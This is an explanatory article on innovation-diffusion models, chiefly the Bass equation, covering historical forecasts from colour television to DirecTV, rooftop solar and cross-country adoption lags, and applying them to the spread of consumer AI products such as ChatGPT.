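# What diffusion research implies about how fast consumer AI products spread

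## How new products spread and what the Bass equation says

Diffusion research is the study, by sociologists, economists and marketing scholars, of how new products, practices and technologies spread through a population. The field's best-known book, *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) by the sociologist Everett Rogers, sorts people by how early they adopt something, from a small group of innovators to the laggards at the end. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned much the same idea into an equation and tested it on household goods. Companies have since used later versions of that equation to forecast how many people will buy a new product, and when. Consumer AI products (chatbots, voice assistants, software agents that act on a person's behalf, and devices built around them) pose the same forecasting problem.

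Much confusion about how fast a product is growing comes from mixing up different measures. Adoption is when a person first buys, signs up for or starts using a product. Use is how often and how much people use the product after adopting it. Penetration is the share of a stated population that owns or uses the product on a given date. The ceiling is the number or share of people who will ever adopt the product, which the Bass literature calls market potential and writes as m.

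A hypothetical assistant app is five years old in a country of 50 million adults. Ten million adults have signed up, and six million of them opened the app in the past week. Penetration is 20 percent in a survey that counts everyone with an account, and 12 percent in one that counts only last week's users. Thirty million adults will eventually sign up, so adoption is a third of the way to its ceiling, though nobody can know that in year five. The company may also report 13 million registered accounts, because some people opened several. All of these figures are correct, but they need not move together, since weekly use can collapse even though the number of people who have ever signed up cannot fall. Real statistics also depend on what is counted. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, point out that mobile phone penetration passed 100 percent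 in several rich countries because people held more than one handset or number.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

Penetration plotted against time usually gives a diffusion curve that looks like a stretched S: slow, then fast, then level. The economist Zvi Griliches studied the pattern in hybrid corn, an improved seed that American farmers took up over several decades. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and crop reporting district:

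share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling, b is the slope (how fast the seed spread), and a is the origin, which sets when the curve begins. These three numbers let Griliches separate areas where the seed arrived late from areas where it spread slowly or stopped at a low level. Griliches (1960) reported that change was fastest near the halfway point almost everywhere. Combines, corn pickers and pickup balers followed similar paths.

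One explanation of the S-shaped curve is that people learn about new technologies from each other. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls this the epidemic model, which assumes that people are slow to adopt a technology because they lack information about what it does and how to use it. In the simplest version, each adopter passes this information on at a steady rate. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then dF/dt = qF(1 − F), where q is the strength of the influence. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end because few people are left to adopt. The equation's solution is Griliches's logistic curve.

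The rival explanation is that people differ in income and need, and as a product gets cheaper and better, each person buys it once it is worth the money to them. This requires no contact between people. Economists call it the probit model, after a statistical method for yes-or-no choices. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, traces it to a paper that the economist Paul David wrote in 1969 and left unpublished for many years.

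Differences in income can produce an S-curve even if no household copies another. Suppose household incomes follow a bell curve around $50,000, with a standard deviation of $15,000, and a household buys a certain device as soon as its income exceeds a threshold. The threshold is $80,000 at launch, and falling prices and rising quality lower it by $5,000 a year. The share of households above it then follows an S-curve, from 2 percent at launch to 16 percent after three years, 50 percent after six, 84 percent after nine and 98 percent after twelve. Real incomes are more lopsided than a bell curve, but Peres and colleagues cite work in which a lopsided distribution also produces an S-curve.

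The two explanations can even yield the same formula. If incomes in the example followed a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fatter tails), penetration would follow Griliches's equation exactly, and the slope b would equal the yearly fall in the threshold divided by a measure of how widely incomes vary. A statistician who had only the yearly penetration figures could fit the epidemic model perfectly and conclude that copying was strong when there was none. A long and clean series might help, since some versions of the two models differ in how growth accelerates at the very start, but figures are scarcest then. In practice, separating the two explanations takes evidence beyond the penetration figures, such as prices, the incomes of early and late buyers, or records of who knew whom.

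The two explanations matter for forecasting because they imply different reasons for growth to stop. If adopters recruit further adopters, a product can keep spreading at a constant price and quality until few people are left to adopt it. If growth comes from a falling threshold, it stalls when the price stops falling or the product stops improving. Many chatbots have a free version, so their threshold probably has more to do with usefulness, trust and habit than with income. Looking back on the corn work, Griliches had similar doubts about the logistic curve and was not entirely happy with a formula that made adoption a function of time. He recalled trying a different model in an appendix to his thesis, where adoption depended on profitability, through better yields and a falling seed price.

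### The equation

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) related the timing of a person's first purchase to the number of previous buyers and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. According to Muller and Peres in *Innovation Diffusion*, the field largely ignored the paper until two critics questioned its practical value in 1972. By 2022, Bass's paper had more than 10,000 citations.

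Bass kept the pull of other adopters and added a pull that works without them. The addition mends a fault in the pure epidemic equation: if nobody has adopted, then qF(1 − F) is zero, and nothing ever starts. As before, F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Bass assumed that a person who has not yet adopted does so at the rate p + qF. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the pull that does not depend on how many others have adopted, such as advertising or a person's own curiosity. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the pull that grows with the share who already have. Multiplying this rate by the share of people still to come, 1 − F, gives the Bass equation:

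dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Researchers long took q to mean word of mouth. Peres and colleagues argue for a broader interpretation, because the equation doesn't specify how existing adopters influence new ones. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, and some purchases signal status or membership of a group. Either effect would raise q even if nobody recommended the product.

To solve the equation, put everything with F in it on one side and split the fraction in two:

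1 / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = [1/(p + q)] × [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)]

Both parts integrate to logarithms. Nobody has adopted at launch, so F(0) = 0, which fixes the constant and leaves

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p·e^((p+q)t)

Solving for F gives the diffusion curve itself:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying F(t) by the ceiling m gives the number of people who have adopted by time t, and m × dF/dt is the number of new adopters per year. Bass assumes each buyer buys once, so yearly sales equal new adopters.

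The date of peak sales follows from the same lines. Multiplied out, the right-hand side of the Bass equation is p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola in F with its top at F = (q − p)/(2q). At that value the ratio (p + qF)/(1 − F) equals q. Hence q = p·e^((p+q)t), and the peak comes at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

This holds when q is larger than p. When p is larger, sales are highest on the first day and fall after that. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

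### A worked example

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of diffusion models from 15 articles. According to Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, the averages that forecasters took from it are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. With these values, eventual adopters adopt at a rate of 3 percent per year at launch, and the rate among those who have not yet adopted rises towards 41 percent as more people adopt.

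With these values, about 4 percent of eventual adopters have adopted after one year, 33 percent after five and 81 percent after ten. Sales peak after ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46 percent have adopted. For the invented app, with its ceiling of 30 million people, this gives 1.1 million adopters after one year, 9.9 million after five and 24.4 million after ten, or 2, 20 and 49 percent of the country's 50 million adults. If the app's ceiling were 15 million instead, it would have half as many adopters at every date, and the curve would have the same shape.

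The table shows what happens to the curve when one coefficient changes and the other stays put.

| | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | q doubled to 0.76 | p halved to 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted after 1 year (share of ceiling) | 3.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| After 5 years | 33% | 66% | 19% |
| After 10 years | 81% | 99% | 66% |
| Sales peak | 6.2 years | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |

Doubling q brings the peak forward by about two years and doubles the share reached by year five. It does not change the ceiling, and it has very little effect in the first year, when there are hardly any adopters to imitate. Ordinary noise in sales figures could easily hide the first-year gap between 3.6 and 4.4 percent, which is much of the reason the coefficients are hard to estimate from early data.

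The course text *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* proves that a stronger pull to imitate brings the peak sooner only when q is more than about 3.6 times p. With p = 0.1, raising q from 0.20 to 0.22 delays the peak from 2.3 years to almost 2.5. When p is that large relative to q, sales start near their maximum, and extra imitation mainly adds sales later on. The textbook averages have a q-to-p ratio of nearly 13, well above the threshold.

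### What the equation leaves out

Nobody in the Bass equation ever stops. F can only rise, and everyone under the ceiling adopts in the end, which suits refrigerators better than apps. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, describe a version with an extra term for people who leave:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

F now stands for current users as a share of the ceiling, μ is the yearly rate at which they quit, and quitters rejoin the pool of potential adopters. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the level at which use settles. With the textbook p and q, that level is 54 percent of the ceiling at a quitting rate of 0.2 a year and 15 percent at a rate of 0.5. The invented app would end up with about 16 million or 4.4 million users, respectively, compared with 30 million under the plain equation. Retention, the share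 of new users still active after a stated time, can therefore matter as much to a forecast of use as any part of Bass's original formula.

The equation also does not measure how much people use a product. A person who asks a chatbot one question and a person who works with it all day each count as one adopter. In the historical records that economists have assembled, intensity of use often does not follow an S-curve. Repeat purchases cause a related problem when the equation is fitted to sales. The course text fits it to Apple's quarterly iPhone sales from 2007 to early 2016 and gets a ceiling of about 2.08 billion phones. Many of those phones are replacements for earlier ones, so the figure does not estimate how many people will ever own an iPhone.

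The equation also leaves out price and quality. *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (Bass, Krishnan and Jain, 1994) multiplies p + qF by a factor that rises when the price falls or advertising grows. The factor depends on percentage changes, so if the price drops by the same percentage every year, the factor is constant and is absorbed into p and q, and the original equation fits just as well. A good fit therefore does not show that price was unimportant. The price may have fallen steadily, in which case the fitted q includes some of the effect of that decline, and forecasts based on it will be wrong once the decline stops. The ceiling may also rise as the product becomes affordable or useful to more people.

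The Bass equation leaves out rivals because Bass modelled a whole category of product. Lilien and colleagues restrict the model to innovations with no close competitor on the market. Chatbots as a group might meet that condition, at least early on, but a single company's chatbot does not, because it can draw users from other firms or lose users to them while the category grows. Later researchers have written versions for competing brands and for successive generations of a product, but these have more coefficients to estimate. Muller and Peres also mention evidence that a large installed base of an older technology slowed the growth of its successor.

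The Bass equation may also describe early sales poorly. It assumes that social influence begins as soon as the first people adopt, but real products often sell slowly for years before take-off, the point at which sales turn sharply upward. Two products with very different waits can have nearly the same p and q, and some products never take off. Lilien and colleagues warn that most published values of p and q describe products that succeeded, and that little is known about the sales patterns of those that failed. A forecaster who takes p and q from an analogue, an earlier product whose curve stands in for the new one's, therefore assumes success and needs a separate estimate of the chance that the product fails.

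## Colour and satellite television: two early Bass forecasts

Two forecasts did the most to establish the Bass model's reputation. Lilien and colleagues accept the model as a forecasting tool only when the product has been on sale for a few periods and the forecaster has those first sales figures, or when it has not launched yet but resembles an older product with a known history. Frank Bass made forecasts in both situations. In the 1960s he forecast colour television sales from early figures, and in 1992 he and his co-workers made a forecast for a satellite television service two years before anyone could subscribe to it.

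### Colour television

Sales of colour television sets were booming in the United States in 1966. According to *Who Is Frank M. Bass?*, a profile by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, people in the industry and on Wall Street saw no end to the boom, but Bass's rough calculations showed a peak and then a decline within a short time. Bass described the model that year in a Purdue University working paper. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, published in 1969, included the long-range forecast for colour sets, with a peak in 1968.

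An analyst's article from the same period presents the view Bass disagreed with. In *The Color Television Industry*, Ward (1966) expected the industry to make 4.5 to 4.7 million colour sets in 1966, 80 percent more than the year before, and to sell 6.5 to 7.0 million in 1967. Ward thought smaller and cheaper sets might push sales higher. Ward reasoned that buyers preferred colour, that few homes had it yet, and that demand tends to spread rapidly in the early stages. The last reason is close to Bass's idea of imitation, but the two differed over how soon the market would run out of new buyers.

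The Bass equation says when that happens. If N is the number of people who have adopted so far, multiplying the equation by the ceiling m gives

new adopters per year = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The term (q − p)N makes sales grow as owners accumulate. The term (q/m)N² reduces sales, and because it depends on the square of N, it is tiny at first and large later. A forecaster with a few years of sales data can estimate the three coefficients by ordinary regression and use them to calculate p, q and m. The first faint sign of a peak is that sales stop accelerating. Ward's figures already contain this sign. Their midpoints imply that sales rise by about two million sets in 1966 and by about two million again in 1967, so annual growth falls from 80 percent to 47 percent.

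By the usual account, colour set sales did peak in 1968. They then fell, but passed that peak in the early 1970s, when many buyers were replacing a set or adding a second one. Bass's model covers only first purchases, so the later rise does not refute it, but it makes the forecast's success less clear.

The eleven durables in the 1969 article are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they look, because Bass fitted the curve to sales histories that were already available. The model reproduced the size and date of the peak well, which shows that the curve has the right shape for those products, but not that a forecaster in year four could have found the peak. Colour television was the only product in the article whose peak still lay ahead, and supply limits affected its early sales. Ward cut an earlier estimate of 5.0 to 5.5 million sets for 1966 because labour, materials and picture tubes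 were scarce. Fitting a curve to those sales would mean treating supply shortages as low demand.

### DirecTV

DirecTV, a satellite television service from a subsidiary of General Motors, sold its first system on June 17, 1994, according to Satellite Today (2000). Planning the launch required a five-year forecast of subscriptions, but in 1992 there were no sales data to fit a model to. *DIRECTV*, the published account of the work, reports that the forecasters used the Bass model and took its parameters partly from a survey of potential customers' stated intentions and partly from what they called "guessing by analogy".

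A survey of intentions mostly helps to estimate the ceiling, because people are asked whether they would ever want the product at a given price. It is little help in predicting how soon they will buy, but the history of an older product can supply p and q, and so the timing. Both steps need judgement. People overstate what they will buy, so the forecaster has to discount their answers, and every figure in the forecast is proportional to the share of them assumed to follow through. If 30 percent of households say they would subscribe and the forecaster assumes that half of them mean it, the ceiling is 15 percent. If the forecaster assumes a third, the ceiling is 10 percent and every later figure is a third lower.

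The forecasters compared the result with actual subscriptions from 1994 through 1999 and judged it "quite good". Multichannel News' *DirecTV Close to Breakeven* reported that DirecTV had 3.7 million subscribers at its fourth anniversary in June 1998. By the spring of 1999 it had more than 4.9 million on its main high-power service, plus more than two million from its purchase of a rival, PrimeStar, according to Next TV's *DBS Eyes Another Strong Year*. DirecTV and its competitor EchoStar together had more than 11 million homes at the end of November 1999, according to Next TV's *DBS Eyes Record Sales in 2000*. Satellite Today calculated that satellite operators had reached 12 percent of American television households in 69 months, and that DirecTV had 70 percent of that market.

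The 1992 forecast was for satellite television as a category, while DirecTV's public target was for its own subscribers. In March 1995 its president still expected 10 million by the turn of the century, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Seventy percent of a market of 11 or 12 million homes is about eight million, so DirecTV fell roughly a fifth short of its target, even with the customers it had bought. The category forecast could be good while the company's was not, because rivals took part of the growth.

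Satellite television was also unusually easy to ask people about before launch. Everybody knew what television channels were, many households already paid for cable, and an interviewer could describe the dish and the price in a few sentences. An interviewer who asked people in 2021 whether they would use a chatbot every week would have had to describe something most of them had never seen, so their answers would have been less useful.

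### Why early sales do not reveal the ceiling

A few years of sales data are usually not enough to estimate the ceiling, m, although the colour television forecast suggests they are. The ceiling affects sales mainly through the term (q/m)N², which is small while few people have adopted. Until that term grows, a forecaster can raise the ceiling, lower q and p to compensate, and get almost the same predicted sales.

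The invented assistant app from the previous section shows how bad this can be. That example assumed a country of 50 million adults, a ceiling of 30 million people, and the textbook values of p and q. The table compares that curve with two others, one with a ceiling of 20 million and one in which every adult eventually signs up. The outer columns use values of p and q chosen to make the early years match.

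| | Ceiling 20 million | Ceiling 30 million | Ceiling 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.0435 and 0.44 | 0.03 and 0.38 | 0.0185 and 0.337 |
| New adopters, year 1 (millions) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Year 2 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Year 3 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Year 4 | 2.41 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Year 5 | 2.63 | 2.94 | 3.15 |
| Total after 10 years | 18.4 | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| Sales peak | 4.8 years | 6.2 years | 8.2 years |

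For four years the three curves stay within 5 percent of each other. Real sales figures vary by more than that because of holidays, price cuts and counting errors, so an analyst at the end of year four could defend any of the three. In one curve, sales peak within the next year, and in another they keep growing for four more. In year five the gap widens to 20 percent, and by then the low curve has passed its peak.

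*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) cites Heeler and Hustad (1980) and Srinivasan and Mason (1986) for the finding that partial early data are not enough to determine the curve's parameters. A forecaster needs a sales series long enough to locate the peak. According to the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, stable estimates require data that include both take-off and slowdown, the two events the forecaster wanted to predict.

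The errors are also systematic. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as they added later observations. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, q fell by about 10 percent and p rose by about 15 percent. They then generated artificial data from the Bass equation, with noise added, and found drifts of about the same size. The drift can therefore occur even when the model describes the product correctly, because there are too few data points to estimate three parameters reliably.

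If those averages held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by roughly 40 percent and the imitation coefficient, q, would fall by about half. Early in a product's life, the typical fit therefore has too low a ceiling and too high a q, and the forecaster concludes that growth is fast and nearly over. A year later, the estimated ceiling is higher and the forecast end of growth is further off. Curves fitted to chatbot use have the same problem.

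Better statistics help only a little. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, note that every standard way of estimating the model is unreliable early on, when there are few observations. They propose a Bayesian version, in which the forecaster starts with a range of plausible values for p, q and m, taken from similar products or expert opinion, and narrows the range as sales come in. One advantage is that this produces a range of forecasts instead of a single line. In the first years, though, the forecasts depend almost entirely on the starting range, so their quality depends on the products or experts used to set it.

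The time between a durable's development and its launch is known before the first sale and can narrow that starting range. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products with a longer wait had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding the length of the wait to a Bayesian forecast significantly improved it early in the product's life.

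### Rooftop solar in Austin

A recent comparison shows how inaccurate forecasts from an early Bass fit can be. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) had records of individual households in and around Austin, Texas, including home values, electricity consumption and the date of any solar installation. They fitted several models to 33 quarters of data, ending in early 2012, and used each to predict installations in the next five quarters.

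In their preferred model, a household without panels decides each quarter whether to install now or wait. Installing is worth more when the system pays back more after the rebate, and when more neighbours within a mile already have panels. The household also looks ahead, so an announced end to the rebate can bring a purchase forward. The Bass model, by contrast, was fitted only to the quarterly totals.

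| Model | Average error over five quarters |
|---|---|
| Household choice, looking ahead | 16% |
| Household's chance of adopting, estimated from its traits and neighbours | 22% |
| Household choice, looking ahead on cost but not on neighbours | 26% |
| Household choice, no looking ahead | 43% |
| Bass model | 47% |

Souyris and colleagues attribute the Bass result to Austin's solar market still being young, with a curve that had not yet taken on an S-shape. The fitted coefficients support this explanation. With p at 0.0005 and q at 0.046 per quarter, the peak formula puts the busiest quarter about 24 years after the data begin and 16 years after they end, which is too far off for the data to confirm or refute.

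The 16 percent figure probably understates the winning model's error, because Souyris and colleagues compared 15 ways of dividing up households and neighbourhoods on the same five quarters that they used to compare the model with the Bass model. The errors ranged from 14 to 38 percent, and versions that ignored neighbours did worst. The result also depended on the formula. When the influence of neighbours entered as a logarithm, so that each extra neighbour with panels mattered less than the last, the error rose to 55 percent, worse than the Bass model's. The comparison was also limited to one city and those five quarters.

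Most of the improvement over the Bass model did not require foresight. The model that estimated each household's chance of adopting from its traits and neighbours included no expectations about the future, and it missed by 22 percent, less than half the Bass model's error. Letting households look ahead brought the error down to 16 percent. Household records did not guarantee a good forecast, though, since the choice model without foresight missed by 43 percent. Such records rarely exist outside the company that sells the product. An outside forecaster of a new consumer app usually has only a few published totals, the same kind of data the Bass model used in this test.

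### Borrowing another product's curve

A forecaster with no usable sales history can forecast by analogy, as the DirecTV forecasters did. The forecaster takes p and q from one or more earlier products (often as an average weighted by how similar each product seems), estimates the ceiling separately, and uses the equation to project sales.

The choice of analogue can matter more than any later step in the forecast. For example, a hypothetical analogue with p = 0.01 and q = 0.30 gives 11 percent of the ceiling after five years, while one with p = 0.03 and q = 0.50 gives 43 percent. Both sets of values are plausible, and before launch there are no sales figures to help choose between them.

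Vartanova and colleagues list unclear criteria for choosing analogues as a recurring weakness in the literature. High-definition television illustrates this. Before its planned arrival in the mid-1990s, the American government had to make policy and funding decisions about it, and three published reports offered sales forecasts that differed widely, according to *High-Definition Television*, a 1993 article in *Management Science*. The article proposed sorting past products into segments by their demand history and by how firms had made and marketed them, then predicting the new product's behaviour from the segment where it belonged. This makes the choice of analogue easier to inspect, but somebody still has to decide where the new product belongs, and a person hoping for a high forecast can find a reason to prefer the faster segment.

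The other weakness of analogues is that the published values of p and q include few failed products, because few people keep a full sales series for something that disappeared. Choosing analogues carefully cannot fix this. The videodisc, a format for playing films at home, is a failure that left some record. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give cumulative sales of 500,000 units by 1984, withdrawal from the market in 1986 and a loss of $580 million. A forecaster looking for an analogue in 1980 would naturally have thought of television sets or other successful home electronics, whose sales curves all end near their ceilings.

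Suppose a forecaster's analogues imply a million buyers in five years, but half of comparable launches fail with hardly any. The analogue forecast then describes only the launches that succeed. The average across all launches is about half a million, although no single product needs to land near it. A more basic limit, according to Vartanova and colleagues, is that a truly new product may have no credible analogue, even though that is when a forecast is most useful.

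### Predicting ownership from ratings

Vartanova and colleagues tried to do without analogues. They asked whether people's impressions of a product, which a survey can collect before launch, predict how many households end up owning it. They studied 65 consumer technologies that reached the American market between 2002 and 2018, including smart televisions, air fryers and self-tying shoes. In spring 2022 they surveyed 678 American adults through Prolific, an online panel of paid respondents. Each person ticked the products that they or someone in their household owned, then rated some of the products they had heard of.

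The ratings used a standard set of questions from research on technology acceptance. The main model used four attributes: how useful, enjoyable and easy to use the product seems, and how far people adopt it because others around them do. Respondents judged what people in general would think, so that even products with almost no owners could be rated. The researchers then had two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate the same products on the same questions without web access.

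For the test, they left out one technology at a time, fitted the relationship between ratings, years on the market and ownership using the other 64, and predicted ownership of the one left out. They did this with ownership figures from 2022 and from a follow-up survey in January 2025.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in ownership (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other technologies | 15.1 |
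| Years on the market only | 14.4 |
| Years on the market and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Years on the market and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Years on the market and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

To check that the gain came from the ratings themselves, the researchers randomly gave each technology another's ratings, and the error rose back to 14.8 points. Ease of use had the most weight for every source of ratings. The list partly avoids the problem with failed products because it includes many things that almost nobody bought. Only 0.3 percent of respondents had an automatic pot stirrer in 2022, and none had a window-cleaning robot.

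An average error of seven points is a large improvement, but the forecasts are still rough. If 20 percent of households own a product, a forecast with that error would be 13 or 27 percent. Errors were larger for well-known products. For the 26 technologies that at least 60 percent of respondents recognised, the error was 9.9 points with Claude's ratings and 13.3 with human ratings.

The main puzzle of the study is why a language model's ratings should beat people's. The least flattering explanation is that the models had already learned, in a general way, which products succeeded. The exact survey figures had never been public, but by 2026 a model trained on public text could have learned that wireless earbuds had caught on and robot nannies had not, and this might have influenced its ratings of how easy or popular a product is. The question about social influence raises the most suspicion,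 because the two models agreed with each other on it and hardly at all with the human respondents. Vartanova and colleagues think the models' answers reflected how widely a product was in use, while people answered about whether those around them used it. If they are right, one of the four predictors partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict.

The researchers looked for this kind of leakage by comparing older and newer releases of each model on sixteen products launched in 2024 and early 2025. If only the newer release's training data included a product's results, that release would rate successes higher and failures lower. The researchers found no such pattern. The test could not cover the 65 technologies behind the main result, because every release's training data included their outcomes. The human ratings, which cut the error by only 17 percent, are a safer guide to what the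 method can do for a product nobody has seen.

The study was much less successful at predicting changes in ownership over time. A forecast that ownership in 2025 would equal ownership in 2022 missed by 3.2 points on average. A forecast based on 2022 ownership and the product's age missed by 2.6 points, and adding the ratings left the error at about 2.6, whichever source they came from. Vartanova and colleagues caution that three years is short and that ownership of most of the products barely changed, which left little to predict. Among the few exceptions, ownership of video doorbells rose from 24.5 to 37.1 percent, and ownership of wearable health monitors fell from 13.7 to 7.7 percent. Sampling error also makes changes harder to predict. If the respondents were split evenly between the study's two product lists, each ownership figure rests on about 340 people, and chance alone would shift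 a 20 percent figure by two or three points between surveys.

So the ratings give some information about the level a product reaches but, on this evidence, none about how fast it gets there. The Bass coefficients were meant to supply the speed. The ownership figures also describe the Prolific sample, not the American population.

The study ends with checkable forecasts. The researchers had the two language models rate eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026, and projected the share of respondents who would own each in 2027.

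| Product | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic chef's knife (Seattle Ultrasonics C-200) | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Countertop cooking robot (Posha) | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Lollipop that plays music through the jaw (Lollipop Star) | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Countertop composter (GEME Terra 2) | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Pocket food-allergen detector (Allergen Alert) | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Earbud that records brain signals (Naox) | 1.1% | 2.3% |
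| Humanoid home robot (1X Neo) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Soft-plastic compactor (Clear Drop) | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Always-listening AI memory wristband (Bee Pioneer) | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Device that blocks microphones (Deveillance Spectre I) | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Humanoid robot for developers (Unitree R1) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The two sets of ratings differ by a factor of two or three for several products, even though they did about equally well on the older technologies. Part of the reason is that the model is extrapolating. The youngest product in the original list had been on the market for four years at the time of the first survey, while the new products will be one or two years old in 2027. The fitted effect of age lowers the model's estimates for all of the new products.

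The forecasts may turn out close to the truth without proving much. Most are below 3 percent, so forecasting zero for every product would be only a few points off. A survey of 700 people also cannot distinguish 0.4 percent from 1 percent, a difference of about four owners. The forecasts for the knife and the cooking robot will be the most useful to check, because at 4 to 8 percent they are high enough for a survey of that size to show them wrong.

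## How long 31 technologies took to reach 139 countries

The forecasts described so far each concerned one country. Economists have also studied how long technologies take to spread from where they were invented to the rest of the world, using records that go back more than two centuries. If that delay has shrunk steadily, a forecaster might hope to estimate it for a new product, such as a chatbot, by extending the trend.

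An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extended this work. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

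### Inferring the arrival date

Historical records seldom show when a country first used a technology. More often they show how much of it the country had in later years, such as tons of shipping or numbers of telephones. Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the shape of that series. Slightly simplified, their equation is

log(use) = a + b·t + log(income) − d·log(income per head) + c·ln(t − T)

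Here t is the current year and T is the year the technology arrived. The constant a differs between countries, while b, c and d are the same everywhere. The two income terms account for bigger economies buying more of everything and higher wages raising the cost of producing with the technology.

The last term shows when the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn treat a technology as a stream of improved versions. A country that has just started adopting gains a lot from each extra version, but the gains shrink as versions accumulate, so growth in use slows towards a steady trend. The last term adds c/(t − T) to yearly growth, where t − T is the time since arrival. Suppose use in some country grew 10 percentage points faster than the steady trend in 1990 and 5 points faster in 2000. The extra growth halved over those ten years, so the time since arrival must have doubled, which puts the arrival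 in 1980.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a working version of the same paper, illustrate the method with steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788. American tonnage already followed a fairly flat path early in the records, so the estimated arrival there is 1813. Argentina's path was steeper, so its estimated arrival is later, in 1868. The estimates for Japan and Nigeria are 1901 and 1959. Japan's fleet was larger than Argentina's by their measure despite the later start, but the constant a accounts for that difference, so it does not affect the estimated date.

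An estimated lag is the number that makes a curve fit, so it can differ from the actual delay before the first ship or telephone arrived. The method also assumes that the curves have the same curvature in every country. The equation explains only 14 percent of the variation in Japan's shipping because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of the country's merchant fleet.

### Lags for selected technologies

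The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' estimates. The range covers the middle 80 percent of countries. The last column shows the lag on their fitted trend line for a technology invented in that year.

| Technology | Invention date used | Countries | Average lag (years) | Range (years) | Lag on the trend line (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | 1 to 92 | 42 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 19 to 71 | 39 |
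| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 12 to 66 | 38 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 | 39 to 65 | 18 |
| PCs | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 11 to 19 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 36 to 38 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 13 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 to 3 | 10 |

Newer technologies clearly have shorter lags, but there are large exceptions. Three technologies in the table date from 1973, and the trend line gives 14 years for each. PCs and mobile phones did take 14 years, but electric cars took 37. The technology alone accounts for 58 percent of the variation in lags and the country alone for 28 percent, but a forecaster with a new product has no lag data for that technology.

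Fink and colleagues' abstract gives an often-repeated lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but their detailed estimates include only two such technologies, 3G at 7 years and 4G at 2 years.

### Putting 2022 into the trend

Fink and colleagues fit this line to all their technologies:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (invention year − 1820)

The lag shortens by 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology is invented, so it halves about every 62 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For a technology invented in 2022, the right-hand side of the equation is 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108, which gives a lag of e^2.108, or about 8.2 years.

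They also fit a separate line to technologies invented after 1990:

ln(lag) = 11.96 − 0.0570 × (invention year − 1820)

On this line, the lag halves every 12 years and is about 1.6 years for 2022. The two lines come from the same paper and method, but their estimates for 2022 differ by a factor of five. A forecaster in 2022 could not have determined from the available data which line to use.

Both estimates are far too long for ChatGPT. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. If "days" means a week, the estimate from the all-technology line is about 430 times too long, and the estimate from the post-1990 line is about 80 times too long. Even the steeper line reaches one week only for technologies invented around 2099.

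Independent data support this speed. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu and Wang (2025) used monthly estimates of web traffic and found that ChatGPT had reached 209 of 218 economies by March 2024, 16 months after its release. The American share of its traffic fell from 70 to 25 percent within the first month, so most use was soon outside the United States. The monthly data cannot show what happened in the first week.

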